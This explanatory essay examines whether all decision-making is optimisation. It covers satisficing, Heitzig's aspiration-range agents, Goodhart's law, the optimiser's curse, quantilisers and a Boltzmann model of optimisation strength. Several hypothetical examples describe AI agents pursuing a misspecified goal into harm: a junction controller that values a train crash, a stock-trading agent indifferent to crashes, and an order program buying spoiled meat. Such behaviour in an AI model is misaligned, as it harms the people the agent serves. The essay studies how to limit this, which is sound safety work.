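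The details of the rule varied from place to place. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut prices sooner, which makes sense because a car that has not sold in a busy market is probably too expensive. So the rules had become adjusted to local conditions, perhaps through learning or the failure of badly run businesses, even though the dealers did not calculate the best price for each car.

Adjusting in this way does not always lead to the best result. *Satisficing*, by Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, presents a mathematical model in which satisficing leads to optimal behaviour in the long run for one class of problems, but only to sensible behaviour for the rest. For example, suppose someone will accept any café she rates at 5 or more out of 10, and her town has two. If she rates them 3 and 7, she will reject the 3 and settle at the 7, the better of the two. If she rates them 6 and 9, she will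 settle at whichever she tries first.

### The cost of finding the best rule

Suppose Priya does want to calculate her best level. She first has to study the market, which takes time, so she has to decide how long to study it. That decision also has a best answer, but finding it would take more study. Schmidtz gives the example of shopping for toothpaste. A shopper who wants to stop searching at exactly the right moment needs information to work out when that is, and with so little at stake, the information may not be worth gathering.

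An agent with limited time cannot optimise at every level. At some point it has to use a method without having shown that the method is the best available. This is a problem for the claim that every decision process is a search for the best option, because some decisions about how to search cannot themselves result from a search.

*We Are Optimizers* replies that satisficers face the same regress. A satisfactory option has to come from a satisfactory set of options, which someone has to choose from a satisfactory set of sets, and so on. The essay suggests that in practice people end the regress with "non-decisions", accepting something without thinking about it. Someone choosing shoes for a party, for example, considers only the shoes they already own. This account is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people optimise at every level.

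The essay also argues, more boldly, that if more thought would always improve a decision, there is no best place to stop, so stopping anywhere is as good as stopping anywhere else and therefore optimal. We can test this argument with Tucker's case of a genie who offers someone as much well-being as they like. If they ask for 1,000 happy years, 1,001 would have been better, and the same is true of any number they could name. The mathematical definition of optimising requires an option that scores at least as high as every other, so no choice in this case is optimal, whereas the essay's argument would make every choice optimal.

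The essay more modestly proposes that a decision counts as optimising if the agent chooses the best option within limits that are only good enough. This describes many decisions reasonably well, but it means that even a careful optimiser relies on other decisions made without searching for the best option.

### Agents that aim for a range

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a minimum standard, so it is still free to choose the best one. Jobst Heitzig wants to build AI agents that deliberately avoid maximising. Heitzig uses "optimise" in the strict sense of trying to find, even approximately, the maximum or minimum of a given function.

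When Heitzig described this plan online, Yonatan Cale doubted that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing was coherent. Cale relied on the coherence argument that an agent which refuses to trade in circles at a loss must have a goal that a utility function can describe. In that case, Cale thought, it made more sense to ask which function the agent was maximising. Cale also asked whether a machine that made as many paperclips as possible, but paused for one second in every hundred, would count as a non-optimiser.

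In reply, Heitzig distinguished being a maximiser from merely behaving like one. The difference depends on whether the agent, or the process that trained it, chose the behaviour by maximising something. On this view, the machine that takes short breaks is still an optimiser, because it looks for the best plan during the other 99 seconds.

Heitzig also discussed the more serious worry that a satisficer might try to maximise its chance of meeting its standard. Suppose an agent has to make 1,000 paperclips. After one count, there is a 4% chance that it has made a mistake, and each recount halves that chance. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible will never stop counting, although its goal is quite modest.

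Heitzig's solution is to specify a range for the expected return, the average total score a policy would achieve, and to accept any policy whose expected return falls within it. The required probability of success must also be well below 100%, which Heitzig explained is meant to stop the task from turning into an optimisation problem "through the backdoor". If we ask for a success rate between 97% and 99%, the agent can stop after one or two recounts.

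### How the algorithm works

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm. The user chooses one or more quantities to track and a set of acceptable average totals, called the aspiration set. For example, the user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. The agent has a model of its environment that gives the probability of every possible result of every action. The model must be finite, and the agent can never return to a state it has left.

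For a single quantity, the algorithm first calculates the lowest and highest average totals possible from each state and after each action. Suppose an agent has to choose two lunches in our canteen, where the soup has 8 grams of protein, the sandwich 20 and the curry 30. The user wants an average total between 38 and 42 grams.

| First lunch | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
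| Soup | 16 grams | 38 grams |
| Sandwich | 28 grams | 50 grams |
| Curry | 38 grams | 60 grams |

The agent then picks a dish in any way it likes, perhaps at random. Suppose it picks the sandwich. The whole range from 38 to 42 is still possible after a sandwich, so the agent goes ahead and needs between 18 and 22 grams on average from the second lunch.

Suppose the agent picks the soup for the second lunch. The soup has too little protein, so the agent also picks a dish with too much, such as the curry, and chooses between them at random. The algorithm makes the first dish picked as likely as the range allows. The agent therefore takes the soup with probability 6/11 and the curry with probability 5/11, which gives an average of 18 grams of protein for the second lunch and 38 for the two lunches together.

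When an action's results are uncertain, the agent waits to see what happens, then sets a new range for the state it is in by moving the old range to fit what is now possible and shrinking it if necessary. Dima and colleagues prove that the average total will always be acceptable if the original aspiration was achievable and the model is correct.

With more quantities, the algorithm marks out part of what is achievable using reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. Two quantities therefore require three policies, whose average totals form the corners of a triangle. At each step the agent picks one action freely and one in the direction of each corner, then finds probabilities for these actions that keep the average within the aspiration set.

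The algorithm seems to be fairly fast. The work at each step grows in proportion to the number of available actions and does not depend on the number of states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their numerical experiments the average number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. They calculated that if the policies' results were spread evenly in all directions, picking policies at random would take 2d + 1 attempts on average for d quantities, or seven attempts for three quantities. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error instead of calculating them from a model.

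The guarantee covers only the average. In our example the agent eats either 28 or 50 grams of protein, so the total is never between 38 and 42. Two sandwiches would have given exactly 40 every time. Dima and colleagues suggest using the free picks to reduce this variation, by preferring actions that keep the total predictable.

Dima and colleagues also suggest using the free picks to make the agent safer. One of their measures, "disordering potential", is the greatest uncertainty about the future that the agent could create from a given state. If it can choose among eight futures, each certain once chosen, the measure is 3 bits, and with two such futures it is 1 bit. The agent should usually avoid states with a high score, since a fault there could do more damage. But they do not want it to minimise the score, because that would be optimising again. They recommend making the safer actions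 more likely without ruling out the others, and compare this to quantilisers, which pick at random from the top few per cent of actions.

### Does the agent still optimise?

The algorithm contains some optimisation in the narrow sense. When there is only one quantity, the reference policies are those that minimise and maximise it, and at every step the algorithm calculates the highest probability it can give to the free pick. But it uses the extreme policies only to work out what is possible. It does not choose the soup or the curry because that dish scores highest on protein or on anything else.

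It is harder to say whether the agent pushes the world towards a state. Its actions put the average total within the range, so the agent steers in the broad sense. But Flint's definition requires a set of target states, and this agent's target is an average over many runs. In our example, no single run ends with a total inside the range.

The example also bears on Cale's argument. The agent accepts a lottery between 28 and 50 grams with an average of 38, but would not accept either amount for certain. No utility function over totals can rank the lottery above both certain results, because a lottery's expected utility always lies between the utilities of its possible results.

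A trader could not exploit the agent this way. Once the agent has drawn the soup, it replaces its old range with one that the soup satisfies, so it has no reason to pay for another draw. Cale could still describe the agent as maximising a function that gives 1 to acceptable policies and 0 to the rest. But that function only restates the user's instructions, and the agent did not find its policy by maximising it.

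### Comparing the candidates

The table gives the answers for all six candidates. For the diners, the baseline for pushing the world is a lunch picked at random.

| Candidate | Maximises under some description? | Pushes the world towards a state? | Searches for the best option? | Responds to feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Only compared with a world without it | No | No |
| Agent that acts at random | Yes | No, unless some of its actions are hard to reverse | No | No |
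| Fixed timetable | Yes | Yes | No, though its author may have | No |
| Rule or habit | Yes | Usually | No, though whoever chose it may have | Depends on the rule |
| Satisficer | Yes | Yes | No, it stops at the first option that is good enough | Yes |
| Agent with an aspiration range | Yes | Yes, but possibly only on average | Not when it picks an action, though some of its calculations do | Yes |

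The answer to all of the last three questions is no only for the rock and the agent that acts at random. But acting at random has a serious drawback, because Dev will still eat the soup on a third of all days even if it makes him ill. A satisficer can decide that a dish that makes her ill is not good enough, and take the next one that is.

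## If every decision optimises, can anyone follow the advice to optimise less?

People who recommend optimising less usually mean something mild, such as aiming less single-mindedly at a number or giving up the search for the best possible plan. Few want anyone to behave like a rock or choose by throwing a die. But if every decision process is optimisation, it is unclear how anyone could follow even the milder advice.

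### Goodhart's law and its recursive version

The main reason for the advice is Goodhart's law, that aiming at a measure tends to make it less reliable. In colonial Hanoi, the French authorities tried to exterminate rats by paying a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails. The number of tails was a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want.

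In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first this helps, but eventually the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Neth discusses a theorem that if resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some of what matters, maximising the proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources used on those things could have raised the proxy instead.

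Some proxies stay more reliable than others when people optimise for them. In the discussion that Kaj_Sotala started, a commenter called betulaster recalled admitting to a professor that they had studied only what was likely to be in the exams. The professor replied that cheating in a good exam takes so much intelligence that the cheater could have passed fairly.

As the blogger nostalgebraist noticed, anything we write down as our true goal will probably turn out to be another proxy. This is a problem for an obvious response to Goodhart's law, which is to find the true goal and aim at that. Brendan Long objected with the example of a donor who judges a COVID-19 charity by official case numbers. The charity could cheat by bribing people not to report cases, but the donor's real goal, fewer actual cases, is still well defined. Kaj_Sotala answered that the donor probably wants fewer cases to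 prevent deaths or help society, so "fewer cases" is a proxy too. If we keep asking what each goal is for, we are likely to reach one that is not well defined.

Abram Demski thought that people who write down a "true goal" and a "proxy" have usually written down two proxies, one better than the other. They can keep writing better proxies, or try to make decisions without an explicit function.

The blogger advised using a strategy that still works reasonably well when our model of the world is wrong. On this view, we should move gradually through the options in between rather than "jump to the end" by calculating the best plan and carrying it out. Demski liked this idea, but neither of them knew how to state it formally.

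### Why the advice seems impossible

Suppose someone has been choosing her lunches by protein alone and no longer enjoys them. She could calculate a new ideal diet and adopt it tomorrow, or change one lunch a week and see how she feels. If every decision process is optimisation, she optimises either way, so telling her not to optimise gives her no reason to prefer the gradual method. And if she prefers it because it leads to better lunches, she seems to be optimising again by picking the higher-scoring method.

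The diner needs some idea of what makes lunches better, but she doesn't need to write it down as a function. Charlie Steiner pointed out in the same discussion that people often expect a strategy to go badly because of what they know about similar strategies, without working out its consequences. She may have noticed, for example, that her friends abandon sudden diets.

The rest of the difficulty disappears if optimisation comes in degrees. People can eat less even though every meal contains calories. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who defended the broadest definition of optimisation in 2020, had written a year earlier about applying less "optimization pressure". So a defender of the broad claim can accept the advice if they can say what there should be less of.

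Worley doubted that optimising less would help enough. He thought that any choice based on an imperfect measure causes some of the harm of optimising, partly because of a statistical effect called the optimiser's curse.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten cafés are equally good, and a diner estimates the quality of each. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning her errors average out to zero. She goes to the café with the highest estimate. That café probably has the highest estimate because she overestimated its quality by a lot, so it will usually disappoint her.

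*The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overrated on average by the following amounts.

| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

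The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which revised some of their original figures. With two options, the average overestimate falls from 0.56 when they are equally good to 0.21 when one is better by 2, and to 0.01 when it is better by 4.

Worley argued that the curse "still happens if there is preferential choice at all", and that satisficers suffer from it too. Several readers replied that being disappointed is different from choosing badly. If one of two cafés is better by 1, a diner who follows her estimates picks it 76% of the time, while a diner who tosses a coin picks it half the time. The first diner is more likely to be disappointed, but she eats better on average.

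One reader imagined an AI system that can compare two options but can't estimate how good either is. Its results can never fall short of its estimates, because it makes none, yet it could make exactly the same choices as a system that estimates the value of every option. Worley suspected that something like the curse would still affect it, but knew of no proof.

The curse can lead to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but for each label someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them, positive or negative, to 45. The highest of those nine labels is 60, so a person who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

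The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with what we already believed. Suppose we expected the boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice add an error with a standard deviation of about 8, so we should move our estimate only about 27% of the way from 45 to the label. The label of 60 then gives an estimate of about 49, and we correctly choose the first box.

Worley answered that we often don't know enough to make this correction, so we just make our errors in the correction instead. The box example supports this claim. If we had wrongly believed that the boxes' contents varied with a standard deviation of 10, we would have revised the label of 60 only to 54 and chosen the wrong box.

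Choosing less strictly also reduces the curse. If the diner picks at random from the five highest of her ten estimates, her average disappointment falls from 1.54 to 0.74. It reaches zero only if she ignores her estimates, so Worley is right that choosing less strictly does not remove the curse. But he also doubted that an agent could optimise weakly enough to be safe and still do better than picking at random. A reader pointed out that someone who helps a friend with an essay without trying their hardest still helps far more than random actions would.

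### Quantilisers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to optimise mildly. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, illustrates the problem with an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which does not care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts with a set of ordinary options, such as things people have done in similar situations, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the best fraction, q.

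Suppose a canteen wants to spend less on food and has a list of 1,000 weekly orders that ordinary cooks might place. One order saves £1, the next £2, and so on up to £1,000. The order that saves £1,000 includes spoiled meat, which does £5,000 of damage, but nobody thought to include that damage in the data used by the program that chooses the order.

| How the program chooses | Average saving | Chance of spoiled meat | Average saving minus damage |
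|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | £500.50 | 0.1% | £495.50 |
| At random from the best 10% | £950.50 | 1% | £900.50 |
| At random from the best 1% | £995.50 | 10% | £495.50 |
| The best order | £1,000 | 100% | −£4,000 |

By choosing from the best 10%, the program gives up about £50 of savings and becomes a hundred times less likely to buy spoiled meat. In general, a quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the ordinary decision makers it started from. If they very rarely do anything disastrous, the quantiliser will rarely do so either.

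However, the 1% chance applies to each order, so if the program places an order every week for 100 weeks, there is a 63% chance that it buys spoiled meat at least once. The guarantee also gives little protection if the ordinary options are already dangerous.

Someone can choose q cautiously without knowing which value is best. A defender of the broad claim could still call this optimising, since 10% is the best fraction in this example. But to work that out, the canteen would need to know how much damage the spoiled meat does, and the program is dangerous because nobody thought about the meat.

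### The Boltzmann optimiser

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat the strength of optimisation as a number, k, that can be turned up gradually. One of their examples is the Boltzmann optimiser, which makes each state x of the world happen with probability

P(x) = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) ÷ (the sum of p(y)e^(k·g(y)) over all states y)

where p(x) is the probability of the state before any optimisation and g(x) is the value that the agent gives it. This is the logit formula from Stahl's proof with starting probabilities and k added. When k is 0, nothing changes. As k grows, the states that the agent values most become more and more likely.

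Cross and colleagues apply their model to an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about everything except the crash. We can see how much harm this does by putting the values into the formula with two sets of starting probabilities. In the first, all four settings are equally likely. In the second, a crash has a probability of 1% and the other three settings have 33% each.

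| k | Average value to people if a crash starts at 25% | Average value to people if a crash starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If crashes start out rare, moderate optimisation is better for people than none or a great deal. It makes the first setting much more common, while the probability of a crash rises only to about 7% when k is 10. If crashes start out common, every increase in k makes things worse. So "optimise less" is good advice in both cases, but optimising a little is better than not optimising at all only if crashes start out rare.

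Cross and colleagues prove that, unless people regard some state as perfect, an agent that optimises without limit can cause a catastrophe by misjudging a single state. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still aim for a crash. Cross and colleagues show only that such agents are possible, not that they are likely, and recommend research into designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers.

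Including everything people care about would not be enough either. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and leave nobody satisfied.

### Small steps and frequent correction

Quantilisers limit how hard an agent optimises before it acts. The other approach is to let the agent act a little, observe the result, and adjust. Shmi, a commenter in the 2020 discussion, described Goodhart's law as the result of optimising in an open loop, and compared it to an amplifier without a feedback circuit. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 100,000 but cannot produce more than 10 volts. For any input above a tenth of a millivolt, the output stays at 10 volts. If engineers subtract a tenth of the output from the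 input, an input of 1 millivolt produces about 10 millivolts, and the output varies with the input again.

Shmi thought that people cannot discover most of what they want by introspection and have only vague feelings that something is right or wrong, so they should proceed cautiously and check those feelings often. This reverses the argument about refusing to optimise, because a person who follows a fixed plan and ignores the results is most at risk from Goodhart's law.

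One of Neth's examples can show what the checking achieves. People care about happiness and beauty, and the true value of a situation is the sum of the two. They have limited resources, so they can reach only combinations for which 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so they maximise happiness. If they start with 3 of each, they might go through the following stages.

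| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Someone who calculates the happiest possible situation and goes straight there ends up in the last row. Someone who moves one row at a time can notice in the third row that things have got worse, and go back to the second. The second row's value of 6.58 is very close to the best possible, about 6.64.

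In what Neth calls "chill optimization", we maximise the best proxy we have, stop if true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. We have to know whether true value is rising or falling, but we don't have to measure it.

Stopping isn't always necessary. If people start with only 2 of each, the true value is 4, so even the last row is an improvement. Neth argues that maximising a proxy will eventually leave us worse off than we are now if the proxy omits something that already contributes so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it.

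### Does measurement error spoil the feedback?

Worley did not think feedback could solve the problem, because a controller has only a measurement of what it controls. Every real measurement contains some error, which influences what the controller does. Worley argued that under enough optimisation, the error comes to dominate the result.

A reader replied with the example of a government that wants fewer mosquitoes and has only rough counts for each county. It will spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but the number of mosquitoes will still fall. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor reads too low keeps the room too warm, but the room doesn't get steadily hotter.

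The same reader thought there would be a serious problem if the government bribed the people who count mosquitoes. Another reader said better instruments would reduce the first kind of error but would not prevent bribery. Worley replied that bribery counts as error too. But this weakens his argument, because then only some errors grow as an agent optimises harder. The dangerous errors are those the agent can increase by its own actions, as when a canteen manager who wants fewer complaints hides the complaint forms.

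*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent mathematical work that makes a related distinction. The results suggest that the most important factor is how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is extremely large, compared with how often the goal itself takes extreme values. Suppose a diner chooses cafés by their online ratings. If no rating is wrong by more than one star, a café rated three stars above average must really be at least two stars above average. But if a few mediocre cafés buy fake reviews that add four stars, they will fill the top of the list. A diner who insists on the highest rating will then probably eat worse than one who picks at random from the top half.

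Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. To do so, they would have to compare the proxy with the true goal, which they don't know how to express mathematically. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent. Stopping early is sensible, but if nobody knows when optimisation becomes harmful, any particular limit could still come too late, or so early that it prevents much useful improvement.

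Chill optimisation doesn't require predicting the turning point, because it relies on noticing the decline once it has started. Neth admits that this can also be hard, since the harm may be delayed or have an unrelated cause. The department that floods the journals with similar papers might lose its reputation only years later, and its staff might then blame a cut in funding.
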